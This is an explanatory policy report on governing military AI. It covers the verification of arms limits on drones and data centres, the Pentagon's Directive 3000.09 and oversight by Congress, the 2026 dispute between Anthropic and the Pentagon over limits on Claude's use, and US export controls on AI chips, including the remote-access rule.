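| **Declared training runs** | Sensors, partial reruns, interviews | Mostly still in research | Misses training that nobody declared |

A weapon's visible features are the easiest to check but reveal the least about its AI. A treaty could avoid the need to inspect the AI by banning all armed drones below a certain size, whether or not they use it. Lamberth and Scharre compare this to Cold War treaties that limited whole classes of missile because nobody could easily see which ones carried nuclear warheads. Such a ban would seriously harm an army like Ukraine's, which would lose its piloted drones too.

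Nuclear inspectors could sometimes use instruments to check what they couldn't see. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles that looked the same, though the INF Treaty banned only one. Inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. But no instrument can yet detect whether a drone's software waits for a person's approval.

Test records would show how a weapon behaved in trials, but the army that owns it could install different software after the inspectors left. A digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software, could show whether a drone carries the version that passed the tests. This works only if inspectors can trust the hardware that reports the fingerprint. Lamberth and Scharre also consider devices that would alert inspectors to every change, or memory that nobody can rewrite. They note that a routine update just before a war could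 set off an alarm and make the crisis worse.

Data centres are easier to check because they are big and hot. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that satellites can reliably spot those that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. One image classifier found every such site in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Smaller sites are harder to spot because one with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can rule out that a state has hidden a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

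Electricity use can reveal smaller sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. Canadian investigators found illegal cannabis farms of about that size by comparing the power entering part of the grid with the power recorded by customers' meters. To hide a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, several times the usual estimate for GPT-4, in 16-chip clusters inside larger businesses, someone would need about 130 of some 235,000 possible sites. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them within two years. American workplace safety inspectors already make about 30,000 visits a year.

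Those figures assume that inspectors recognise every hidden cluster they visit and that nobody has falsified the grid data. The second assumption is reasonable when a government searches for lawbreakers on its own territory, but it fails if the government itself is hiding the chips. Parshall's method would therefore be much more useful to the US government for policing American companies than for checking on the Chinese government.

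Inspectors could also track AI chips. One company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten think this makes it feasible to track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in existing estimates, researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner. Many of the rest are probably traceable too, but around a million might remain unaccounted for. Dodge and Hochberg doubt that inspections or ceilings can work for computing power, yet they want strict controls on chips, including those already sold. Their policy would need much of the same tracking, although it wouldn't need China's consent.

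Finding the chips doesn't show what they are doing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts AI with uranium, whose level of enrichment inspectors can measure. A data centre shows no physical trace of whether its calculations were permitted. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent ways to find out:

1. Security features in the chips record what they run.
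2. Devices on the network cables copy the data that passes between chips.
3. Sensors measure power use and other physical signs, and inspectors compare them with the declared work.
4. Whistleblowers report violations through a protected channel.
5. Inspectors interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
6. Intelligence agencies spy on the project.

The last three could start with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues say states could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make much more progress. Some chips already have basic security features, but a rival has to trust that the manufacturer didn't leave a secret way to bypass them.

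A simple check is to compare the power a data centre draws with the power its declared chips should draw, as Scher and Thiergart (2025) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Parshall puts the rated power of an H100 server at about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so a data centre with 80,000 declared H100s should draw no more than about 104 megawatts before cooling. If the meter shows 130 megawatts, the owner has to explain the other 26.

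Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, and inspectors rerun a few randomly chosen intervals on a computer that both sides trust. If the developer falsified a tenth of the intervals and the inspectors rerun 20, they have an 88% chance of picking at least one that was falsified. Researchers still need better ways to spot data and code designed to fool this test.

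A cruder option that needs little new technology is to make owners switch off any chips that inspectors can't verify. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require this. Inspectors can easily confirm that a machine is off, but governments would accept the economic damage only if they were extremely frightened of what the chips might produce.

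### Why is a large training run easier to observe than a drone?

Parshall estimates that a run of 10²⁷ calculations would need about 20,000 H100s for two years and would use 32 megawatts. Buying those chips, connecting them to the grid, cooling them and employing people to repair them all leave evidence. By contrast, a drone's onboard computer may use ten or twenty watts, and an army can copy new software onto thousands of drones in a day without changing how they look.

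A military may also be able to build its model without a large training run of its own. Lamberth and Scharre note that training a model takes far more computing power than using it, and that anyone can adapt a published model without repeating the original training. An army could download an open model and use a small cluster of chips to train it further on pictures of tanks. A system that detects every 20,000-chip project would miss this.

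Large training runs may not stay easy to observe either. Between 2012 and 2021, the computing power needed for a given level of performance in image recognition halved every nine months. At that rate, a job that takes 10,000 chips today would take 625 in three years, well below what satellites can reliably detect. A treaty would have to keep lowering its threshold, and inspectors would have to search a growing number of ordinary buildings.

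Verification is therefore most promising for the largest AI projects, which are at the centre of the dispute over superintelligence, and least promising for the drones and targeting software that armies already use. States will probably have to limit those by setting rules for behaviour that others can see, or by limiting the drones themselves.

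## Who checks what a military or intelligence agency does with AI?

Foreign inspectors are unlikely to be able to examine a targeting system like Maven, so most checks on such software have to come from the country that uses it. In the United States, senior Pentagon officials, military lawyers, testers, inspectors general, Congress and the courts are responsible for these checks. In 2026 one of the suppliers, Anthropic, also tried to act as a check and lost its Pentagon business as a result.

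### A drone's route through Directive 3000.09

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is an internal order, not a law. It bans no weapons and mainly requires senior officials to approve some of them.

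Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches a ten-kilometre square for a certain type of truck and attacks any it finds. Under the directive, as in the CCW experts' draft, naming a type of truck doesn't count as selecting a target. The drone is therefore autonomous and needs approval twice.

Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree that the plans are sound. They check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment and takes account of the risk to bystanders. The drone must also stop or ask for instructions if it can't finish within the intended time and area. Before troops use it in operations, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research official, and the three need evidence that testers tried the drone against realistic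 enemy countermeasures, that operators understand its limits, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended. If the Army later makes a big enough change to the drone's algorithms, targets or surroundings, both reviews start again.

| System | How the directive treats it | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| **Drone that homes in on a truck its crew chose** | Semi-autonomous | No |
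| **Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while a sailor supervises** | Exempt, because it defends a crewed ship against objects | No |
| **Automatic jammer aimed at enemy radars** | Exempt, because it uses no lethal or physical force | No |
| **Drone that searches for a type of truck** | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| **The same ship's gun, set to fire at people** | Autonomous, and the exemption covers only objects | Yes, twice |
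| **Maven, or a cyber weapon** | Outside the directive | No |

A weapon's place in this table depends partly on how its owner plans to use it. A missile that finds its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its crew follows tactics that make other targets unlikely to come into view. Each service decides for itself whether a weapon is exempt and records the decision. A working group of officials can advise, but only if the service asks. A service in a hurry therefore has some reason to describe a borderline weapon as semi-autonomous.

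Maven is probably the biggest gap. It played a large role in the Iran war, but the directive doesn't cover it because it isn't a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which would close the gap.

### What is an "appropriate" level of human judgment?

The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". The US government has said elsewhere that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. Judgment can mean deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. An operator who chooses the square, the hour and the type of truck to attack could therefore meet the requirement.

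Pentagon officials sometimes describe the rule as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one official cites the directive as evidence that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive doesn't require this, though it may be true of current practice. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the policy.

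Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for keeping such ambiguous terms and the option of a waiver. If there is an urgent military need, any of the four officials involved can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate rules on testing and legal review, though Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive some of those.

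Outsiders can't tell whether the senior review has ever stopped a weapon. The Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review, according to Breaking Defense (2023), but four years later it didn't answer the same question. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision of the directive made approval easier by making the procedure clearer. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch told the outlet that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint". That seems right, since the directive is a way to build autonomous weapons carefully, and a government that wanted fewer of them would need a different rule.

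President Trump's June 2026 order required the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year after that. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to use their judgment. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a new version by early December. Yearly reviews could keep the rules up to date with the technology, but they also give officials a regular chance to loosen the rules without asking Congress.

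### Lawyers, testers and inspectors general

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I requires the treaty's members to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law. The United States is not a member but reviews its weapons anyway, and the directive requires a legal review whenever a service buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can direct it at a military target. For the truck-hunting drone, the last question depends on how often its software mistakes a bus for a truck, which the lawyers can learn only from testers.

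Lawyers also have to be free to give unwelcome answers. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said he didn't want military lawyers to be roadblocks to the president's orders. The reviews continue, but a lawyer who objects to a favoured weapon now takes a greater personal risk.

Congress set up the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983 because it didn't trust the services to judge their own weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half, to 46, saying it duplicated work done elsewhere. The administration's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

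Good tests of AI weapons need many trials. Suppose testers want to show that a drone attacks the wrong object less than once in 1,000 attacks. They need about 3,000 trials without a mistake to be 95% confident, because a drone with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would still have a 5% chance of passing them all (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With 300 perfect trials, they could only rule out an error rate above about 1%. If a new model replaced the old one every 30 days, they would need to run 100 trials a day and start again with each model.

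Simulation can supply many of these trials cheaply, and the directive requires testers to use it whenever feasible. But a simulated battlefield contains only the decoys and camouflage that somebody thought to include. An office with half its staff and a third of its budget would have to rely more on simulations and have fewer people to notice what they leave out.

Inspectors general are supposed to check whether officials follow the rules. The Pentagon's inspector general can read classified files, interview staff and report to Congress. But the defence secretary can legally block an investigation that touches on intelligence or operational plans, if he tells Congress why. In January 2025 President Trump fired the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A federal judge later found that these dismissals broke the law but didn't reinstate anyone.

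### What would the Senate's framework add?

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would put much of Directive 3000.09 into law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that the committee passed the bill by 18 votes to 9 and that the provision would effectively override Trump's order to revise the directive. The Arms Control Association notes that the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI while keeping people responsible for the use of force.

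The draft requires that operators be able to supervise a system and intervene or stop it, and that a fail-safe allow manual control. The system must also keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. If the truck-hunting drone hit a bus, investigators could see what its camera recorded and why its software chose the bus. Similar records for Maven might settle the dispute over its part in the Minab strike.

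The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, much like the error logs that the Chinese scholar Sun Chenghao proposed. In a near miss, the drone might turn towards a bus and its operator stop it in time. Near misses are usually much more common than disasters, and recording them would also show how often human supervision works, which accident reports cannot.

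The draft forbids using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to also ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, so AI could still draw up the list of targets from which a president chooses.

The draft is vaguest about the role of people. It repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS reports that it doesn't explain what such judgment would involve. S. 4682, a bill before the U.S. Congress, has similar rules on supervision and fail-safes, but they apply only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A military service could argue that a drone built to fly through jamming can't have a stop button for its operator. That is sometimes true, but the exception would then cover the weapons that are hardest for people to supervise.

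Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology could be out of date within six months. This is a good reason to leave technical standards to the Pentagon, but a weaker argument against requiring records and incident reports, which would be useful however the technology changes. Horowitz thinks Congress could make a real difference by writing into law the human role in decisions about force.

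LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that the full Senate then voted 50 to 46 on 14 July to take up the draft, short of the 60 votes needed. The House passed its own bill eight days later. An earlier draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a programme for reporting AI incidents and an update of policy on autonomous systems. Some form of incident reporting therefore had support in both chambers, which improves its chances.

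Negotiators released their text on 8 December. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) announced it in two sentences, without saying what became of the rules on human control. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has provisions on the testing office's deputy directors and annual reports. It also sets up a test and evaluation repository, which in the House committee's draft was a list of test facilities, unlike the Senate's repository of incidents. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers still disagreed on some points. No part of the Senate's framework binds the Pentagon until both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it.

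Congress can also pressure officials directly. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes provisions in the Senate's draft that restrict officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Such a restriction gives a senior official a personal reason to send Congress an overdue report.

### Britain and the European Union

The Cove, a website for Australian soldiers, finds three wordings for human control among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same law. The British wording, "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, is about as vague as the American one. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the British government to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, but the government declined.

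British rules cover more kinds of AI. The Ministry of Defence's main policy, published in November 2024, applies to AI across defence, including decision-support systems like ASGARD, and makes named senior officers responsible for managing the risks. Britain must also review new weapons under a treaty, Additional Protocol I. But it doesn't publish the reviews, and the ministry that wants the software also assesses it. Parliament is not considering any equivalent of the Senate's draft.

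The European Union's AI Act, the most detailed AI law in force, doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and governments insisted on keeping it that way.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company sells the same image-recognition software to an army and a police force, the police version has to comply with the act but the army's doesn't. A general-purpose model like Claude or Gemini also has civilian users, so its developer has to meet the act's rules for such models before selling it in Europe. The act may therefore indirectly make some military AI a little safer, but EU officials can't inspect how the French or Polish army uses it. Oversight of that use depends on national law, which differs from country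 to country.

### Who oversees the intelligence agencies?

In the United States, the intelligence committees of the House and Senate receive secret briefings and control budgets. A special court approves some kinds of surveillance. Each large agency has lawyers, a privacy officer and an inspector general. In Britain, judicial commissioners must approve the most intrusive warrants, and a committee of Parliament examines the agencies' work. Most of these arrangements predate modern AI and focus more on what the agencies may collect than on the software that later ranks, links or summarises that material.

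American rules on AI have recently changed. President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security came with a list of forbidden uses, such as tracking people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. It also required agencies to keep an inventory of their riskiest systems. Trump's June order cancelled the memorandum and its guidance. The White House told officials to write a replacement within 90 days, as close as appropriate to the rules for civilian agencies, and to add a classified annex. The order itself forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which adds little because existing laws already forbid it.

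Congress has added a more modest check. Section 6602 of the 2026 defence act requires the intelligence agencies to track how well their AI performs and to document what it can and can't do, according to ARI, a group that lobbies for AI safety rules. A committee could learn from these records that a translation tool fails on a certain dialect, but only if its members know to ask.

The National Security Agency's collection of Americans' phone records shows how secrecy weakens oversight. A special court had approved the programme since 2006, and the intelligence committees knew about it. But the court heard only the government's side, and members of Congress who objected couldn't tell the public why. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a related programme because the people suing couldn't prove that the government had spied on them. A month later James Clapper, the director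 of national intelligence, told a Senate hearing that the agency did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans, but documents that Edward Snowden leaked that June showed that it did.

Once the programme was public, ordinary oversight worked quite well. A federal privacy board found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, an appeals court ruled the programme illegal, and Congress ended it in 2015. These overseers all existed before the leak, so the main thing missing was an opponent who knew about the programme. The board is weaker now because President Trump removed three of its members in January 2025, leaving too few to make decisions.

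Agencies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. If a foreign army learned which of its radio codes an American model could break, it would change them. That risk doesn't justify hiding how many systems an agency uses, what kinds of error they make, or which rules apply to them, and the military publishes more than that about nuclear weapons.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had supplied Claude to the Pentagon on terms that barred its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The January 2026 strategy required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which would have removed both limits. American forces were already using Claude in operations, and O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that it played a part in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, that January.

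When Anthropic refused the new terms, Hegseth gave it until 27 February to accept them. He threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. His other threat was to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy could sabotage or spy on military systems. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it.

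Hegseth chose the label, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. The next day, the United States went to war with Iran and used Claude in the war effort. Commanders would be unlikely to rely on software in wartime if they feared sabotage. The Arms Control Association calls the Pentagon's actions "unprecedented".

The label goes further than cancelling a contract because it affects other companies. A firm that makes radios for the Army, for example, can't use Claude in that work. Hegseth first claimed that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic at all, but the formal notice in March covered only their work for the Pentagon.

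Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In March Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the government's actions because she found it likely that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other statute while the case continued. In September, Defense News reported, a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting. These cases concern the government's powers over its suppliers, so they can't settle whether the limits Anthropic wanted were wise.

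OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the deadline. Its contract allows use for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 lets a weapon select its own targets after a senior review, this clause forbids less than it seems to. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules as they stood in early 2026, even if the directive later becomes weaker. After public criticism, the company added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI's rule that the models stay in the cloud is probably a stronger limit than any of these terms.

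Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, according to The Information. The agreement reportedly states that the models are not meant for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions.

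Trump's June order makes it riskier for other suppliers to follow Anthropic. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the American law firm Crowell & Moring interprets this as referring to companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The order's wording is less direct, because its clause on suppliers concerns the power to switch off or alter a system, not limits written into a contract.

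### Should a supplier have a say?

The Pentagon's best argument against letting suppliers set conditions on military AI is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. A supplier's opinions can also affect a battle. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to turn on Starlink, his satellite internet service, near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Some people thought Musk was right, but Ukrainians had not elected him to make that decision. If eight suppliers each had their own conditions, an officer in the middle of a war might also have to remember which model could help with which task.

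This argument would be stronger if elected representatives had decided the questions in dispute. Congress has passed no general law on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. Amodei points out that agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. People once had to search such records a few at a time, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. "Any lawful use" therefore includes things that legislators never considered because they weren't practical when the laws passed.

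One argument for letting suppliers set limits is that they know their products better than their customers do. Anthropic has tested Claude far more than any army has, and it can see how the model was trained. If it thinks Claude is too unreliable to choose targets alone, a sensible customer should want to know why. Aircraft makers also set maximum loads, and air forces rarely object that this undermines democratic control.

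But the Army knows the battlefield better than a developer like Anthropic does, including what a drone's camera shows in fog, how often the enemy uses decoys and whether any civilians remain in a village. The developer's expertise is also much more relevant to the dispute over weapons than to the one over surveillance. Anthropic would object to Claude sorting through millions of people's records even if Claude did it very well. That objection is about values, on which the company's staff have no special authority, though they are as free as anyone else to refuse the work.

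Refusing to sell a product is different from taking control of it after selling it. A government at war can't accept a supplier that might switch off its software during a battle, and the June order reasonably forbids that. A company that states its limits before signing doesn't create this danger, because the government can buy from someone else. The Pentagon did so within hours, which also shows how weak a check one company's refusal is. It can delay a use of AI and bring it to public attention, but it can't prevent that use while competitors are willing to sell.

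Tan connects the dispute to the disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon. A clearer definition would have helped, since Anthropic and the Pentagon could have argued about particular weapons instead of a phrase. The maker's knowledge would probably be most useful in testing. A law could require suppliers to disclose known failures to the Pentagon's testers and to congressional committees, and leave the decision to officials voters can remove. That would work only if the testers had enough staff to read what the companies sent them.

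## How do export controls on AI technology work, and what is the case for them?

Testers, military lawyers and congressional committees can restrain only their own country's forces. To limit China's military AI, the United States withholds chips, the machines that make them and, since November 2026, remote access to chips in other countries. It also wrote a rule on model weights in 2025 but never enforced it.

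Most export controls require a company to get a licence rather than banning exports outright, and whether it gets one depends largely on BIS's review policy. The company should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial" and a licence under a "presumption of approval", while officials can decide either way under case-by-case review. BIS can therefore loosen or tighten the controls a great deal by changing its review policy, without changing the list of controlled goods.

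### What makes a sale need a licence?

BIS considers what an item can do, where it is going, who will get it and what they will use it for. Each row gives an example of a sale that needs a licence:

| What BIS considers | Example |
|---|---|
| **Performance and destination** | A fast AI chip for a data centre in Shanghai |
| **The buyer's headquarters** | The same chip for a Chinese company's data centre in London |
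| **The buyer's name** | Ordinary American parts for a company on the Entity List, BIS's trade blacklist |
| **Use** | Ordinary American parts for a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips |
| **The technology behind the item** | A fast AI chip that a Taiwanese factory makes for a Chinese designer, using American machines |

The headquarters test is meant to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) dates the test to November 2023. It later moved to a part of the regulations that the government stopped enforcing in May 2025, so exporters had some reason to think it had lapsed. In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) said the test had applied all along. This was the tightening that Moolenaar welcomed in June, although according to BIS the rule hadn't changed.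 Data centres that had received chips without the necessary licence could keep using them until further notice.

The Entity List restricts companies by name, so a listed company can easily evade it by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but six weeks later it suspended that rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Diplomacy also affects which companies are listed. *US delays DeepSeek blacklist, exposing AI export-control dilemma* (Li, 2026) reports that Washington held back from adding DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 others while it tried to contain tensions with Beijing.

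The foreign direct product rule lets the United States restrict whom a Taiwanese factory may supply, which American law doesn't normally do. Under BIS regulations, American controls can apply to a product made abroad if the plant that made it, or a major part of that plant, is itself the product of certain American technology or software. TSMC uses American machines, so it needs a licence to make a fast AI chip for a Chinese designer, even if the chip never enters the United States. It has a strong reason to comply, because BIS could cut off its supply of machines and spare parts.

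Because a designer might lie to the factory about what a chip is for, factories must presume that an advanced chip is meant for AI data centres unless they have evidence otherwise, such as a low transistor count confirmed by an approved packaging company. A November 2026 rule leaves designers in some countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

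Refusing to sell chips would achieve little if China could buy the equipment to make equally good ones. BIS has therefore controlled machines for making advanced chips since October 2022, and Americans need a licence to help Chinese factories produce such chips. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to an AI chip. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports eight new and eight revised entries on the control list, covering memory, machines and related software.

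### How BIS measures a chip

BIS scores a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. An AI chip can typically do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives about the same score at either precision. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 624 trillion 8-bit ones. Either way its TPP is 4,992, just above the main threshold of 4,800.

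| Nvidia chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Compared with 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A100** | 624 | 4,992 | 4% above |
| **H20** | 296 | 2,368 | About half |
| **H200** | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 times |

If this were the only threshold, a company could sell smaller chips and let the buyer connect more of them. A third of an A100 would have a TPP of only 1,664. BIS therefore also considers performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is 6.04, and a third of it would have the same density. Chips with a density of at least 5.92 need a licence if their TPP is at least 1,600.

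A lower tier covers chips with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it narrowly avoids both criteria. Nvidia designed it for China after BIS published these numbers. With a fixed threshold, exporters know clearly what they may sell, but engineers can also design chips to fall just below it.

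TPP also leaves out how fast a chip can fetch data from its memory, which often determines how quickly a language model can write an answer. The H20's TPP is only 15% of the H100's, but it moves about 4,000 gigabytes a second, more than the H100, so it is much better at running models than one would expect from its TPP. The government began considering memory speed in April 2025, and BIS added a limit on it to the published rules for AI chips in January 2026.

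### Four years of changing rules

The first version of the chip test, in October 2022, required a licence only if a chip had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia reduced the A100's connection speed to 400 gigabytes a second, kept its calculating speed the same and sold the modified chip to China as the A800.

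BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended this by replacing the old test with the present one. It also required licences for exports to many more countries, because chips could reach China through them. Most buyers in those countries could still expect approval. Some companies complained that the rules were too complicated and took effect too quickly. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile machines and parts.

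In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control AI chips worldwide. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) let about 18 close allies buy them fairly freely and set caps for most other countries. It also controlled the weights of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless their developers had published the weights.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce this rule, after protests from industry and American allies. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 and removed the category for model weights. The government can still act against one developer at a time, as it did with Anthropic's latest models in June 2026.

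US policy on selling chips to China changed several times in 2025. In April, according to a securities filing by Nvidia, the administration began to require a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory speed, the speed of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. In December President Trump allowed sales of the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's TPP, in return for 25% of the revenue.

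BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the H200 decision into a rule that January. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. AMD's MI325X, which BIS names as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the limit just above it. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well over the limit.

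Sellers must show that the exports won't delay American orders, an American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen its own customers. Shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, so a company that had shipped 400,000 H200s domestically could send China up to 200,000. Their combined TPP would equal that of more than 1.3 million H20s.

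The January rule also had the odd effect of making it easier for a Chinese company to receive an H200 in China than in Malaysia. A chip for the company's data centre in Shanghai qualified for case-by-case review, but one for its data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial. Perhaps BIS thought that it could check direct shipments from the United States more easily.

### Renting chips in other countries

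A Chinese company that can't buy a chip can still rent one in a data centre abroad. It sends its data and code there, trains the model, and downloads the result. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains why this was legal. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, long before training a chatbot required thousands of chips.

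Businesses took advantage of this gap. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed International put billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips into data centres across Southeast Asia and sold their computing power to Chinese technology companies.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), announced on 16 November and in force three days later, is meant to stop this. Anyone who sends controlled chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, and even if it takes on such customers after buying the chips. In these regulations, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the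 rule by not asking questions.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, counting every chip at one data centre or across several that work as a unit. A data centre could therefore provide Chinese customers with 757 H200s (a total TPP of 11,984,824), but not 758.

The rule is probably much better at preventing Chinese companies from training leading models than from running them. By Parshall's estimate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take a year on about 4,000 H100s. The H200 calculates at the same speed, so 757 H200s would need more than five years. The threshold is therefore low enough to prevent a Chinese company from training a leading model at one site. If the company rented 757 chips from each of 20 unconnected data centres, it would have more than 15,000. It would struggle to train one large model on them, because the chips have to exchange data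 constantly, but it could easily use them to run a model it had already trained.

The controls exempt commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat, but the chips that run them could also train a language model at night. Data centre operators would have to monitor what their customers run, and as with arms control, it is easier to find the chips than to find out how they are used.

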